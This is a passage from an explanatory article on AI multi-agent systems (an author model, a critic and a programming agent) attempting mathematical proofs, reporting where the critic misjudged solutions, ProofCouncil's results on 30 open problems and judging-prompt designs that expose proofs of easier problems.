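The critic's main miss was on Problem 8, where it accepted a necessary fact that the cited sources don't prove. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the solution to GPT-5.5 Pro again, which partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After seeing the human solution, it changed this to major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim had no proof. The model could locate the gap but underestimated how much work it would take to fill, and an instruction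 to find gaps doesn't give it the ability to judge that.

On Problem 3, the critic made the opposite mistake. In every round, it rejected a solution that the referees passed with minor revisions. This may be partly because its instructions let it accept only a full answer to the stated problem. The solution settled the question for many values of a parameter p but left others open, such as 3/10.

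In several cases, the programming agent found counterexamples to intermediate claims, which the author could then drop. This helped most when the author had made a concrete claim to test, and less when the author lacked an overall strategy. A model's review of the logs suggests that the system often got stuck trying to fix one fault without getting closer to a proof.

Schmitt and colleagues also tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from working mathematicians, at about $213 per attempt, and received 21 reviews. No reviewer reported a false proof of the stated problem. Five outputs were complete solutions, two looked promising, eight made useful partial progress, four made little progress, and two correctly solved easier problems than the mathematicians had intended. The team revised the prompts between runs in response to such feedback, so these figures don't describe one fixed system.

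A critic that reads the problem the same way as the author is unlikely to catch that last kind of failure. One of Naik and colleagues' judging prompts addresses it more directly by making the judge state what the problem requires, what the proof establishes, and then any difference between them. This could expose a proof that covers only a special case. If the problem is ambiguous, only someone who knows the intended meaning can settle it, which is a reason to have the model state its interpretation before starting the proof.
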